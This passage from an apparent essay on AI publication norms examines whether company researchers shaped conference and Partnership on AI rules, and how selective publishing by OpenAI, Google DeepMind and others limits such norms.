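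The norms covered papers and not products, which suited companies, but this isn't good evidence that company researchers shaped them. Conferences handle papers, so any rule a conference makes will apply to papers. Proposals from outside companies had the same limit. Hecht and colleagues, most of them academics, wanted to change the peer review of papers and grant proposals, and for products they could only ask journalists to put harder questions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's scoring system was also for papers.

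The criticism is stronger against PAI, because the companies were members and PAI could have asked them for commitments about products. It did some of this in other projects. In 2020 it published 12 principles for labelling manipulated media on social networks, and it was working on standard documentation for machine learning systems. It also launched a public database of more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. In one, police reportedly arrested a social media user after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". PAI would be unlikely to have collected such reports if it existed to protect its founders from awkward questions. But the principles and the documentation were voluntary, like the publication norms, and the six recommendations of 2021 left product launches to future work. PAI did not publish guidance on deploying large models until more than two years later.

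Company researchers also disagreed too much to act as a bloc. In 2019 OpenAI argued for delay and Salesforce for immediate release. Commercial interests could explain both positions, since withholding a model protects an advantage and releasing it attracts developers. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a company might call secrecy a safety measure. PAI repeated the point in 2021, writing that it was difficult to tell real concern about consequences from an effort to protect valuable technology. No norm adopted by 2021 gave outsiders a way to make that distinction.

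Company researchers clearly had the opportunity to steer the norms, but there is little evidence that they did so deliberately. Their presence could still have influenced the norms without leaving a record, for instance by making some proposals seem unrealistic before anyone wrote them down. Such influence is hard to prove or rule out.

### What companies published after 2022

All of these norms depended on companies continuing to publish. PAI called peer review a key place to intervene because formal publication leads to jobs, tenure, grants, citations and prestige. Those rewards go mostly to individual researchers. A company also has to consider what a rival could learn from the paper, which mattered more once large models became commercial products.

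In May 2022 Meta still released its OPT models much as PAI might have wished. By contrast, OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Two master's students had rebuilt GPT-2 from what OpenAI and others published, but nobody could have rebuilt GPT-4 from its report. OpenAI stated its reasons publicly, as Brundage and colleagues had asked in 2018, but readers could not tell which reason was decisive.

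Several of the people who ran the NeurIPS reforms came from Google DeepMind, which later became more guarded about publishing as well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. The delay resembles the timed release on PAI's earlier list of options, but its reported purpose was to keep a competitive advantage, which PAI had not intended the list to serve.

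Companies still publish. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published an account of two cryptographic attacks. But when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of more serious weaknesses that December, they agreed with each other and the US government on what to disclose, and conference rules played no part.

Conference rules are less useful than they look because companies choose which projects to submit. Suppose a company completes ten projects in a year and submits the six that reveal least to its rivals. Its researchers answer every question on the checklist honestly, and ethics reviewers find little to worry about. The other four projects could still carry serious risks, but the reviewers would never see them. A stricter checklist would improve the six papers without affecting the other four projects, and if it were strict enough to annoy the company, the company might submit only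 five papers.

Companies can choose not to submit papers, which gives them some leverage over conferences, whoever the chairs are. Organizers want the best-known laboratories to take part, and they can guess which demands would drive them away. University researchers don't have that option, because they need publications to get jobs and grants. A norm that relies on publication therefore constrains academics most, although by 2026 companies were training the most capable models.

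PAI's later work partly reflects this change. A company can follow PAI's deployment guidance without writing a paper, and the guidance covers even models that the company never releases. Following it is still voluntary, and outsiders still depend on the company to tell them whether it has done so.
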